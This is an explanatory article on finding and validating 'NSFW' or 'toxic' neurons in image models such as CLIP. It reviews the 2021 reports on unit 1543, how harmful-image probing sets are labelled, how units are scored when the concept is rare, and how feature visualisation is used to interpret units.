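# Harmful-content concepts in single neurons of image models: finding them and testing whether they hold up

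## Units, concepts and the first reports of harmful-content neurons

Image models are neural networks that classify, describe or generate pictures. Companies train the large ones mostly on material collected from the web, which includes many sexual, violent and hateful images. Since 2021 researchers have reported single components inside these models that respond strongly to such images, and have called them "NSFW neurons" (for "not safe for work", a common label for sexual and other explicit content) or "toxic neurons". Such a component might be evidence of what the training data contained, or it might serve as a ready-made filter. Engineers might also switch it off to try to remove the model's ability to recognize or generate such content. These uses all depend on the finding being sound, which it may be in some respects but not in others.

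### Units, activations and concepts

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. A unit, or neuron, is one entry in such a list, and its activation is its value for a given image. Many image models are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each grid records how strongly one pattern appears at each place in the image. Each channel counts as one unit, and researchers usually take the grid's average or highest value to get one activation per image.

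A concept is a property that a person can describe and that an image either has or lacks, such as "shows nudity". Mathematically, it is a labelling function c(x) that equals 1 if image x has the property and 0 otherwise. A unit outputs a number a(x) for each image x. The unit detects a concept if, on a particular set of labelled images, a(x) tends to be high when c(x) is 1 and low when c(x) is 0.

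Nobody assigns these roles in advance. Training adjusts all the weights together to do well at one task, and a unit that matches a human category is a by-product. Many units don't match one. A polysemantic unit, for example, responds to several unrelated concepts. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to both cars and the heads of cats.

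A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a concept from all the activations of a layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Ablation means setting a unit or direction to zero, or to its average value, and measuring what changes.

### CLIP and text-to-image models

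The early reports concern CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training pushes the vectors of a picture and its caption together and those of mismatched pairs apart.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, set out the procedure. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 image–caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for all N × N combinations of image and caption. A learned scale factor turns these similarities into scores s(i, j) for image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

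−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ],

which is small only when the true caption outscores every other caption in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million image-text training pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Captions were the only supervision, so the visual concepts CLIP learned depend on what people write about next to pictures, which includes sex, violence and ethnic groups. Goh and colleagues see the abstract units on CLIP's image side as a natural result of this training, because captions have topics and the image encoder has to represent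 those topics to match images with captions.

OpenAI trained eight CLIP models, five with a ResNet (a convolutional network) as the image encoder and three with a vision transformer. The units that became famous are in RN50x4, a ResNet-50 scaled up to about four times the compute.

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a caption. In training, engineers add random noise to captioned images, and the model learns to predict that noise using the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts its predictions step by step. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, one such model, on hundreds of millions of captioned images after filtering out violent and sexual ones. Generators need a text encoder, and *AEIOU* (2024), a paper on defences against explicit prompts, describes CLIP as the most widely used one. But a generator that uses only CLIP's text encoder has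 none of CLIP's image-side units, so findings about those units do not transfer to it.

### Four claims in one phrase

Calling a unit an "NSFW neuron" may involve any of four claims. The unit may be selective, firing for explicit images and little else. It may be complete, firing for most explicit images. It may be causal, meaning that the model uses it, so changing it changes the outputs. And it may be stable, meaning that researchers find it again with other labelled images, in another training run or by another method.

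A unit can easily have selectivity or completeness without the other. If we flag every image with a(x) > t for some threshold t, selectivity is precision, the share of flagged images that show the concept, and completeness is recall, the share of images showing the concept that get flagged. A unit that fires only for one style of studio pornography could have near-perfect precision and still miss drawings, phone snapshots and every image of violence. A unit for bare skin would catch most nudity but also fire for photos of beaches and newborn babies.

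The causal claim needs an intervention, or at least a trace of how the unit's signal reaches the output, because a unit can track explicit content even if later layers don't use its signal. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) found that neither a unit's direct path to the output nor its overall contribution captured what it does. They traced the signal through the later attention heads (components that move information between parts of the image) and found that each unit's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. A harmful-content unit could therefore have a real effect that an average over ordinary photographs would hide.

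Stability matters because one layer can hold thousands of units, and someone who searches through them with a small set of images will find a few that seem to match almost any label.

### The CLIP neuron study of March 2021

Both early reports date from 2021 and are based on looking at units, with very little measurement of the harmful-content ones. People still cite them and use their vocabulary.

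Goh and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published their survey of CLIP's units in the online journal *Distill* on 4 March 2021. Their main finding was that some units respond to one subject across photographs, drawings and written words. Unit 244 of RN50x4, the best-known example, fires for people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". They compare this to a 2005 neuroscience result, in which single neurons in human patients responded to a particular celebrity in photographs, drawings and the written name.

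The researchers named a unit by looking at an image synthesised to activate it strongly, the real images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures. They checked 50 units from the final convolutional layer by hand and judged 38 (76%) interpretable, 9 (18%) polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 3 (6%) not interpretable. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%.

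The interval accounts only for sampling error from drawing 50 units from a large layer, not for the judgement of the people who sorted them. "Interpretable" here means that a person could name the unit, which is weaker than showing that the name predicts the unit's behaviour on new images. If 18% of units respond to several unrelated subjects, a unit that fires for explicit images may well also respond to a subject that nobody looked for.

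Goh and colleagues write little about harmful content. In a passage on sensitive topics, they mention a "toxic" unit that responds to hate speech and sexual content, but they do not analyse it further. They add that such a unit need not make a model worse, since it might help CLIP match hateful images with captions that refute them. The label is open to question because hate speech and pornography have little in common visually and are linked mainly by being banned on websites. The unit could represent something like "content that gets removed", or it could be polysemantic and respond to two separate things. The researchers settled this kind of question for the cat-and-car unit with synthesised images, which showed a whole cat's head as well as car parts, but they published no comparable argument for the toxic unit.

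The reported Hitler unit responds to his face and body, Nazi symbols and relevant historical documents, as well as loosely related things such as German food. The image synthesised to activate it shows swastikas and a figure who seems to be giving a Nazi salute. Such a unit tracks a subject that appears in both propaganda and school textbooks, so using it to flag hateful images would confuse depicting the subject with promoting hate.

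The same study gives stronger evidence for a Donald Trump unit. The team collected about 650 images spread over the unit's whole range of activations and labelled them by hand. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations related to Trump, which measures the unit's selectivity at the top of the range. Goh and colleagues note that this method shows a unit's precision but not its recall, because images of a rare category that fail to activate the unit are lost among the huge number of images near zero. A unit can also respond to something different at lower activations. One unit that fired most strongly for African flags and country names responded mostly to people's ethnicity at the far more common middle levels.

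The study also contains causal evidence, again for other units. To check its account of how CLIP represents emotions, the team fed the model a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the relevant unit, and confirmed that the score of the matching emotion word went up. On stability, Goh and colleagues compared several CLIP models and found that the set of people with a dedicated unit varied, and only Trump had one in every model. They report none of these checks for the toxic unit or the Hitler unit. For those two, the article supports only a loose form of selectivity, based on the strongest examples, and provides no evidence for the other three claims.

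A model can recognise a concept even if researchers find no single unit for it. In a summary published alongside the article, OpenAI wrote that CLIP often recognised that a photograph showed San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, although the team never found a San Francisco unit. The information was presumably spread over many units. A model can likewise distinguish explicit images without having an NSFW neuron.

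### Unit 1543

Alongside the study, OpenAI extended Microscope, its public catalogue of model units, to cover every unit of CLIP RN50x4. Anyone could now look up a unit and see its synthesised image, top real images and matching text. Later that year, three researchers outside OpenAI used the catalogue to make the best-known claim in this field.

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) audited LAION-400M, an open collection of about 414 million image–caption pairs. The collection's makers had filtered it with CLIP, keeping only pairs whose image and text vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. The audit found pornography, depictions of rape and racist material. The paper argued in part that CLIP was a poor filter, because its training data might never have been cleaned of pornography. The "flagship example" was unit 1543, in the last block of RN50x4's image encoder,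 and an appendix presents three pieces of evidence about it.

Birhane and colleagues concluded from three pieces of evidence that they had found "what can be thought of as an NSFW-neuron". The first is the synthesised image, in which they saw unmistakable sexual anatomy. The second is the set of real images that activate the unit most, drawn from ImageNet (a standard set of labelled photographs) and YFCC (a large collection of Flickr pictures). They describe these images as vividly NSFW. The third is a list of the text strings that best match the unit, almost all of them sexual, with match values up to 0.44.

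The real images are the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, and they support the claim that the unit is selective at its highest activations. They do not show what it does at ordinary activations, where most images lie. The text list needs more caution because its strings are machine-made exaggerations, much like the synthesised image. Goh and colleagues describe the method as a search that alters text step by step to raise its match with a unit. The paper also gives no match values for other units, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.44 is high.

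Still, the text is the closest thing to causal evidence in the appendix. Under an approximation that Goh and colleagues call "somewhat extreme", CLIP's similarity score is linear in the activations of this layer, so a unit that matches sexual text should raise the score of sexual captions when it activates. Birhane and colleagues did not test this by changing the unit and measuring the result. They also do not report what share of explicit images fail to activate the unit or what share of harmless ones activate it, and they did not look for a counterpart in a second model. They therefore provide no evidence of completeness or stability. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless write that units can capture illicit content in "robust and recoverable ways", and ask whether people could smuggle illegal images inside a model's weights. One unit in one model cannot show robustness, and synthesising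 an image with recognisable anatomy does not show that a photograph can be recovered.

This report seems hardly independent of the earlier one. Goh and colleagues had already described a unit that mainly detects pornographic content and has a secondary role in representing arousal. The matching text they printed for their "erotic" unit appears almost word for word at the top of the list for unit 1543. Both papers very likely describe the same unit of the same model, examined with the same tools, and so report one discovery rather than two.

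Birhane and colleagues also wrote that the unit gives an indirect glimpse of CLIP's closed training set. This is plausible, since a unit tuned to explicit images is hard to explain if the training data contained none. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, calls the data "unfiltered", but OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP says that the company crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. The card also lists YFCC100M among the training sources, so any explicit YFCC pictures on the unit's page are better evidence about the training data than the unit itself or the page's ImageNet pictures, though OpenAI may have used only part of YFCC100M. Nobody outside the company can inspect the training set to check, because OpenAI has said that it will not release it.

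The audit also contains figures relevant to filtering, although Birhane and colleagues do not connect them with the unit. LAION's makers had used CLIP to tag each image as "unlikely", "unsure" or "NSFW". For three search words, the auditors found 25,201 pairs whose caption or web address contained one of several sexual terms. CLIP had tagged 1,355 of them, about 5%, as NSFW. The comparison is rough because the terms included "hot" and "adult", which also occur in harmless captions. Even so, a gap that wide is a reason to doubt that a model will catch explicit images just because it has a unit for them.

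## Labelling harmful images and scoring every unit against them

The 2021 reports started from units that looked interesting and described the images that activated them most. A systematic search starts from images that someone has labelled as harmful or harmless. The images are run through the model, and every unit in a layer is scored by how well its activations match the labels. This gives a ranking, with figures for precision and recall. But the figures for the top units depend on what the labeller counted as harmful, which images were in the set, and how many units were scored.

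### What the label covers

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP to ignore NSFW content, so they first had to define it. They report some results under seven categories from I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that people wrote for image generators. Their training data uses twenty finer labels, which they map onto the seven. The right-hand column below adds what a viewer would have to recognise in each case.

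| Category | Finer labels | What a viewer has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | hate | A symbol, text or caricature, and how the image uses it |
| Harassment | harassment | A relation between people, often clear only from a caption |
| Violence | violence, suffering, humiliation, harm, abuse, brutality, cruelty | An act, an injury or its aftermath |
| Self-harm | suicide | An injury or a situation, and who caused it |
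| Sexual content | sexual, nudity | Bare skin and anatomy, or a sexual act |
| Shocking images | bodily fluids, blood, obscene gestures | Colours, textures and hand shapes |
| Illegal activity | illegal activity, drug use, theft, vandalism, weapons | Objects and acts whose legality varies by place |

Nudity is the most visual of these concepts, because skin and anatomy look much the same from one picture to the next. Sexually explicit content is a different concept, because a nude in a life-drawing class isn't explicit and a picture of a sexual act may show little skin. Violence ranges from a fist fight to a bombed street. A hate symbol has a fixed shape that a unit could easily detect, whatever the symbol's purpose in the image. Self-harm and illegal goods depend on facts that the picture doesn't show, such as who made a cut or whether a rifle's owner has a licence.

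Each category needs its own score because there is little reason to expect one unit to cover all seven. Poppi and colleagues balanced their data across the twenty labels, two of which are sexual. A unit that caught every sexual image and nothing else would therefore have a recall of about 10% against the pooled label "unsafe" and would look like a poor detector, despite detecting sexual images perfectly.

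The boundary of each category is also a matter of judgement. When Yahoo released an open classifier for explicit images in 2016, it warned that what counts as NSFW is subjective and depends on context, and it limited the model to pornography for that reason. Automatic classifiers also differ widely in what they mark as NSFW. When Poppi and colleagues ran two on the I2P prompts, a small language model fine-tuned to detect adult content marked 52.8% of the prompts as NSFW, while GPT-3.5 marked 13.9%.

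### Collecting the images

One way to get labelled images is to generate them. Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 100 hand-checked pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, then used it to rewrite captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, so that each contained one of the twenty kinds of harmful content. They turned the rewritten captions into images with a generator trained on NSFW material. The resulting dataset, ViSU, has 165,000 entries, each pairing a safe image and its caption with an unsafe image and its caption.

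Twenty people checked 1,000 of these sets and judged only 73.2% of the "unsafe" images to be unsafe. A unit that fired for exactly the images people find unsafe would have a recall of 0.73 against such labels, and the score wouldn't show whether the errors came from the unit or the labels.

Paired images can share a scene and differ only in the harmful element. A unit that fires for one and not the other then probably responds to that element. But *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) criticises ViSU for "significant semantic noise", since many of its unsafe captions are only weakly related to their safe versions, and offers NSFWCaps, whose pairs are more closely matched. ViSU's safe images are also photographs, while its unsafe ones come from a generator, so a unit that responds to the look of generated pictures would separate the two sets without being sensitive to harm. Generating the safe images with the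 same model would remove this difference.

A detector can also label real images. Poppi and colleagues use NudeNet, which specialises in nudity, and Q16, which covers a broader range of inappropriate content. Scoring a unit against NudeNet's labels measures how well it agrees with NudeNet, including NudeNet's mistakes. These mistakes matter most when the concept is rare. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, and that a detector finds all 50 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces about 500 false positives, so only about one in eleven of the images labelled harmful is labelled correctly.

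A prompt's category is an even weaker label for the generated image. When Poppi and colleagues gave I2P's sexual prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4, NudeNet and Q16 together flagged 24.8% of the images.

Poppi and colleagues took real unsafe images from three sources: part of NudeNet's training data, a public list of NSFW web addresses, and the Socio-Moral Image Database, which psychologists built to study moral judgement. Only the last covers more than nudity and pornography. Sexual images are much easier to collect in bulk than pictures of harassment or self-harm, which may be one reason people find "NSFW neurons" more often than units for other kinds of harmful content.

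The harmless images need as much care as the harmful ones. A hard negative is a harmless image that resembles a harmful one. Medical photographs, paintings of nudes and swimwear advertisements help test whether a unit responds to bare skin rather than to sexual content. Images of toy weapons provide a similar test for a unit thought to detect weapons. News photographs of a war are harder to label because they show violence, and the labeller has to decide whether that is enough to make them harmful.

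Random web images contain few hard negatives such as swimwear and art, so a search that relies on random images will miss a unit's failure to distinguish these from explicit images. Suppose a unit cannot tell explicit images from swimwear and art but ranks them above all other harmless images. If swimwear and art make up 1% of the harmless images, the unit's AUROC is still 0.995. Against the hard negatives alone, it is 0.5, the same as guessing. Both figures belong in a report on the unit.

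Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so researchers ordinarily cannot build a probing set for that category, and any claim that a unit detects it has to rest on indirect evidence. Even where material is legal, researchers may not want to share it. Poppi and colleagues withhold ViSU's explicit images and give verified researchers only the text and the settings needed to regenerate the images.

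Finally, researchers should split the images before the search begins, using one part to find the unit and the other to test it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, state this as a general rule, because a label chosen to fit one set of images will fit that set better than any other. Near-duplicates, which are common on the web, should stay on the same side of the split, as should the two halves of a safe–unsafe pair.

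### From activations to a ranking

Scoring starts by pooling each convolutional unit's grid of activations into one value per image. Using the mean or the maximum affects which concepts score highly. If a hate symbol on a badge activates one cell of a 9 × 9 grid at 10 and the rest are zero, the maximum is 10 but the mean is about 0.12. A scene that activates every cell at 0.5 would have a higher mean but a lower maximum.

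The next step is a threshold t, above which the unit counts as "on". Researchers often set it so that the unit is on for a fixed share of images, such as the top 5%. Each image then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), where the unit is on and the concept is present; false positives (FP), where the unit is on without the concept; false negatives (FN), where the concept is present but the unit is off; and true negatives (TN), where neither holds. With n images in all, the usual scores are

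accuracy = (TP + TN) / n

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the unit and show the concept, divided by the number that do at least one of these. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless image in which the harmful image activates the unit more, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the unit ranks the images no better than chance.

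The last step is to sort the units by one of these scores. The definitions are worth checking when comparing papers, because Oikarinen and colleagues swap "precision" and "recall". They treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activation, not the activation as a prediction of the concept, as someone looking for a detector would.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the first systematic search of this kind, compared units with regions of images. Its dataset, Broden, combined five existing collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and added colour names and whole-image labels for scenes and textures. The paper tested every unit in a layer against 1,197 concepts.

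Each unit's threshold was the value that its activations exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. The unit's activation grid was enlarged to the size of the picture, and the area above the threshold was compared with the outline of each concept. The score was the IoU of the two areas, with pixels counted across the whole dataset. A unit counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeded 0.04.

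The 0.04 cut-off looks very low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the original paper gives no reason for it. Even the best units it shows reach only about 0.30. Bau and colleagues had already reported that other cut-offs change how many units qualify but not the order of the networks they compare. Scores are low partly because a unit can be on for far fewer pixels than the concept covers. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a unit is on for 0.5%, the unit cannot score above 0.10, even if every pixel it marks lies inside the concept. Random overlap would score less than 0.005, so 0.04 is well above chance. At 0.04, about 42% of the area the unit marks lies on the concept, but the unit misses about 96% of the concept's area. Calling such a unit a "detector" is generous, especially if someone wants to use it to find every instance.

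In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of the labels written by other people.

The same study gives a reason to look at single units. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to that layer's 256 activations, which mixes every unit with all the others but preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Human concepts therefore match individual units more often than they match arbitrary directions, at least for the everyday concepts in Broden and this one network.

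A search for harmful content would need different masks. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a concept missing from the dataset, and Broden's labels are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model and computed the scores on held-out images. The airplane unit it gives as an example has an IoU of 9%. A segmentation model could also provide masks for bare skin or weapons, but nobody can outline harassment, so whole-image labels are better for categories that depend on the situation.

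### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces human labels with labels from CLIP. The method takes any collection of images and any list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English, and uses CLIP to score how well each word matches each image. It records each unit's mean activation for every image and picks the word whose scores across the images best fit those activations.

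Their preferred measure of fit starts from the images B that activate the unit most. In its simpler form it is

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that word t describes all the images in B. The second term lowers the score of words that would suit the images of almost any unit, and λ sets how strongly. The version that Oikarinen and Weng settled on gives slightly less weight to each image further down the ranking and none beyond the hundredth. In a set of 50,000 images, a CLIP-Dissect label thus describes the top 0.2% of a unit's range. It says nothing about recall.

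To check the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used the final layer of an image classifier, where each unit stands for a known class. CLIP-Dissect named the right class for 95% of the units with images from ImageNet, but for only 46.2% with images from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures of other things. Hidden units have no predefined meaning, so people judged their labels, and found them a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

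The method can sometimes identify a unit's concept without any images of that concept, which matters particularly for material that researchers cannot hold. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet the method gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. CLIP could match the units' weak reactions to other pictures with the right words. Someone might similarly look for a unit that responds to explicit images without owning any. Any unit found this way would need further testing, because the success rates were below 40% even on output units, whose concepts are unusually clean.

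Using CLIP to label CLIP's own units is also circular. If CLIP has a blind spot for some kind of hateful image, its units and its labels may share it. The audit of LAION-400M makes this a concern, since CLIP's tags seemed to miss so many explicit images. The choice of images also matters. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Concepts* that any method based on activations inherits the biases of its dataset, and they instead interpret the weights of CLIP's attention heads directly.

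### When the concept is rare

Most kinds of harmful content are rare among images on the open web, which strongly affects the scores. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, simulate a concept with a base rate of 0.001 and a unit that is on for 5% of images. The probability that an image both shows the concept and activates the unit is 0.0009. In 50,000 images, 50 would show the concept, and the unit would be on for 45 of those and for 2,455 others.

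The table shows the scores for this unit, for an unrelated unit that is on for a random 5% of images, and for the first unit again on a set where half the images show the concept. The AUROC is based only on whether the unit is on or off.

| Score | Detecting unit, base rate 0.001 | Unrelated unit, base rate 0.001 | Detecting unit, base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.93 |
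| Recall | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.86 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Accuracy is useless here because almost all the images are harmless and leave the unit off, and these images determine the score. A unit that switches on for 90% of the images containing the concept gets almost the same accuracy as one unrelated to it, and a unit that never switched on would beat both with 0.999.

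Precision changes from 0.018 to 0.95 although the unit is the same in both columns. Researchers therefore can't directly infer precision on the web from a probing set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless images. They have to recalculate it for the base rate of the collection where a filter will be used, because lower precision means that more of the images it flags are false alarms. Recall and AUROC don't depend on the base rate, so they carry over if the images within each group are typical.

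The threshold also partly explains the very low precision. If a unit is on for 5% of images and only 0.1% show the concept, precision cannot exceed 0.02, and the simulated unit reaches nine-tenths of that limit. At a higher threshold, the unit might be much more selective, as CLIP's Trump unit is at the top of its activation range. Reports of precision for a rare concept should therefore include several thresholds and the recall at each.

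Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores more generally by taking units with a suitable label and damaging the label in two ways. First, they removed half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a concept that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. Second, they doubled the number of positives by adding random images, which imitates a concept that is too broad. A sound score should drop in both tests. Accuracy failed both, while IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the ordinary correlation between activations and labels passed.

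AUROC, with the unit's activation as the predictor, did not detect missing labels. Suppose that 1% of images show nudity and that a unit ranks all of them above everything else. Its AUROC for "nudity" is 1. If only a random half of the nude images are labelled as positives, its AUROC is still above 0.997, because the other half makes up a tiny fraction of the negatives. A high AUROC for "pornography" therefore cannot rule out that the unit responds to nudity in general. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of these failures to imbalance between positives and negatives, so a more balanced set or a comparison with hard negatives would help.

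### The best unit out of thousands

All these scores come from a sample, and a different sample would give somewhat different values. Yan and colleagues ask how far the measured similarity between a unit and a concept can lie from the true one, meaning the value over the whole population of images. They call an explanation faithful if the true similarity is high. Their theorem assumes a finite set C of candidate concepts and a probing set drawn at random from the population. Let r(δ) be a margin of error that a single score exceeds with probability at most δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept c in C satisfies

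| measured sim(unit, c) − true sim(unit, c) | ≤ r(δ / |C|).

If each concept has at most a δ/|C| chance of an error larger than the margin r(δ/|C|), the chance that any of the |C| concepts has one is at most δ. This step is called a union bound, and it requires a wider margin when there are more candidates. If no error exceeds the margin, the winner's true similarity is at most 2r(δ/|C|) below the best available, because the winner's estimate may be too high by one margin and the best candidate's too low by another.

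For AUROC, Yan and colleagues give the margin as

r(δ) = √[ log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ],

where log is the natural logarithm, ρ is the base rate in the probing set and n is its size. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.012 if half the images show the concept. At a base rate of 0.001 it is about 0.19. The total number of images has barely any influence in the second case, because for a rare concept ρn is simply the number of harmful images, here 50. Adding 50,000 more holiday photographs to the set would not help.

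The theorem covers one unit compared with many concepts, but the same union bound works when searching many units for an NSFW neuron, with the number of units in place of |C|. The last convolutional layer of CLIP RN50x4 has 2,560 units. Searching all of them for the best match to a concept with a base rate of 0.001 raises the margin from 0.19 to about 0.34. The bound then does not rule out that a unit unrelated to the concept, with a true AUROC of 0.5, could rank first with a score of 0.84. Also trying 20,000 different words as labels would raise the margin to about 0.46, which is nearly the full distance between chance (0.5) and a perfect score (1.0).

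These margins cover the worst case for any unit and any concept, so they are wider than the usual error. The standard formula for a unit unrelated to the concept gives a more typical figure. With 50 harmful images and many more harmless ones, such a unit's measured AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The highest of 2,560 independent scores would usually be about 0.64, or 3.5 standard deviations above 0.5. Real units are correlated, so the effective number of candidates is smaller. A top AUROC of 0.65 on such a set is therefore very weak evidence that the unit tracks the concept, though luck is an unlikely explanation for a score of 0.95.

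A score can have a narrow margin and still fail to distinguish two units. In simulations, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy settles on its true value fastest, and that for a rare concept precision and IoU settle faster than recall and AUROC. But for the two units in the table, the accuracy margin at n = 50,000 is 0.006, more than three times the difference between their accuracies. The AUROC margin is wider, at 0.19, but the units' AUROCs differ by 0.43, so AUROC can tell them apart.

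The theorem also covers only sampling error. If a detector mislabels swimwear as pornography, a larger set only makes the wrong answer more precise. If the harmful images come from one website and the harmless ones from COCO, the set is not a random sample of any population, and the margin does not apply to the web. Yan and colleagues use a separate method, which resamples the set, to test whether a label stays the same when the probing images change.

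The simplest remedy for selection error is to test the top-scoring unit on images that were not used in the search. The margin then has to cover only one unit instead of 2,560. This helps even a team with no new images. If the team searches half of its 50,000 images and tests the top-scoring unit on the other half, the test has only about 25 harmful images, but its margin of about 0.27 is still smaller than the 0.34 from searching and scoring on the whole set. A margin of 0.05 would require about 740 harmful images for a unit chosen in advance, or about 2,300 if the same images were also used for the search.

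## Looking at what activates the unit

A search over labelled images yields a unit and a score, such as an AUROC of 0.95 for nudity on held-out test images. The score doesn't show what in those images activates the unit, which could be anatomy, large areas of skin, bedroom lighting or a website's watermark. To find out, researchers look at images that strongly activate the unit, either picked from a dataset or synthesised, a technique known as feature visualisation. The 2021 claim about unit 1543 rested largely on the two methods together. Both methods concentrate on the unit's highest activations, where it can behave quite differently than it does on ordinary images.

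### The strongest images in a dataset

Finding the images that most activate a unit requires no special technique. Researchers run a collection of images through the model, sort them by the unit's activation, and look at the first ten or twenty. The images are real, and they often vary enough to show that the unit responds to more than one subject. Images further down the list show what activates the unit more weakly.

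However, the unit may not respond to what its top images have in common. If most of a collection's bedroom photographs come from pornographic sites, a unit that responds to bed linen will have explicit top images. The collection also limits which concepts a viewer can identify. If it has no pictures of injuries, the top images for a unit that responds to gore might show raw meat and red paint, and the viewer would name the unit after those.

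*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives the first of these problems as a reason to synthesise images. An optimised image should contain the things that raise the activation and leave out things that merely tend to appear with them.

### From noise to a picture

A network's activations change smoothly enough with its input that a computer can work out how a small change to each pixel would affect a given unit. Feature visualisation starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the activation. This is gradient ascent, and each step is

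x ← x + η ∇ₓ a(x),

where x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, ∇ₓ a(x) is the list of its sensitivities to each pixel, and η is the step size.

This procedure fails on its own because it fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a network. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty R(x) for unnatural images. The procedure then maximises a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

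The penalty can target differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses the fine patterns but also real edges. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. The image can also be shifted, rotated or rescaled slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up.

The strongest approach uses a learned image prior. Researchers take a generator G, a network trained on real images to turn a short code z into a picture, and search for the code that maximises a(G(z)), so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the prior.

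If a supposed harmful-content unit merely responds to smooth, skin-coloured surfaces, a generator that has learned to draw people may activate it with a naked body. A viewer would then wrongly conclude that the unit represents anatomy, when only the generator has learned it. A generator trained without images of weapons also cannot reveal a unit that detects them. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that any regularisation is already an interpretation, because it expresses the unit's response in terms of natural images before anyone looks at the result.

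A single run also gives a single picture, which may show only one of several things that activate the unit. To get more variety, researchers optimise several images x₁, …, xₙ at once and add a diversity term:

maximise Σᵢ a(xᵢ) − μ Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(gᵢ, gⱼ).

Here gᵢ summarises the style of image i by recording how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places, and μ sets how strongly the optimisation favours differences between the images. In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, the plain method produced eyes and curved edges that looked like the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes, and they shared the texture of fur. The top dataset images were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

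A diverse set of visualisations might help with CLIP's "toxic" unit by showing whether sexual content and hate speech turn up in separate pictures. But requiring the pictures to differ can add things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, so a second subject would need checking against real images. Goh and colleagues also found it hard to get usable visualisations from the largest CLIP models and could not explain why.

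### The lowest scores of Yahoo's classifier

Gabriel Goh (2016), in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, applied a learned prior to explicit content five years before the CLIP neuron study, on which he was also first author. Yahoo's open classifier scores images from 0 (safe for work) to 1 (not safe), and Goh searched for high-scoring images using a generator trained on an unrelated set of natural images. The generator's random pictures looked like abstract art and got low scores, but optimising them for a high score produced clearly pornographic images. Since the random pictures contained nothing pornographic, the classifier must have directed the search towards pornographic images, even if the generator supplied the shapes.

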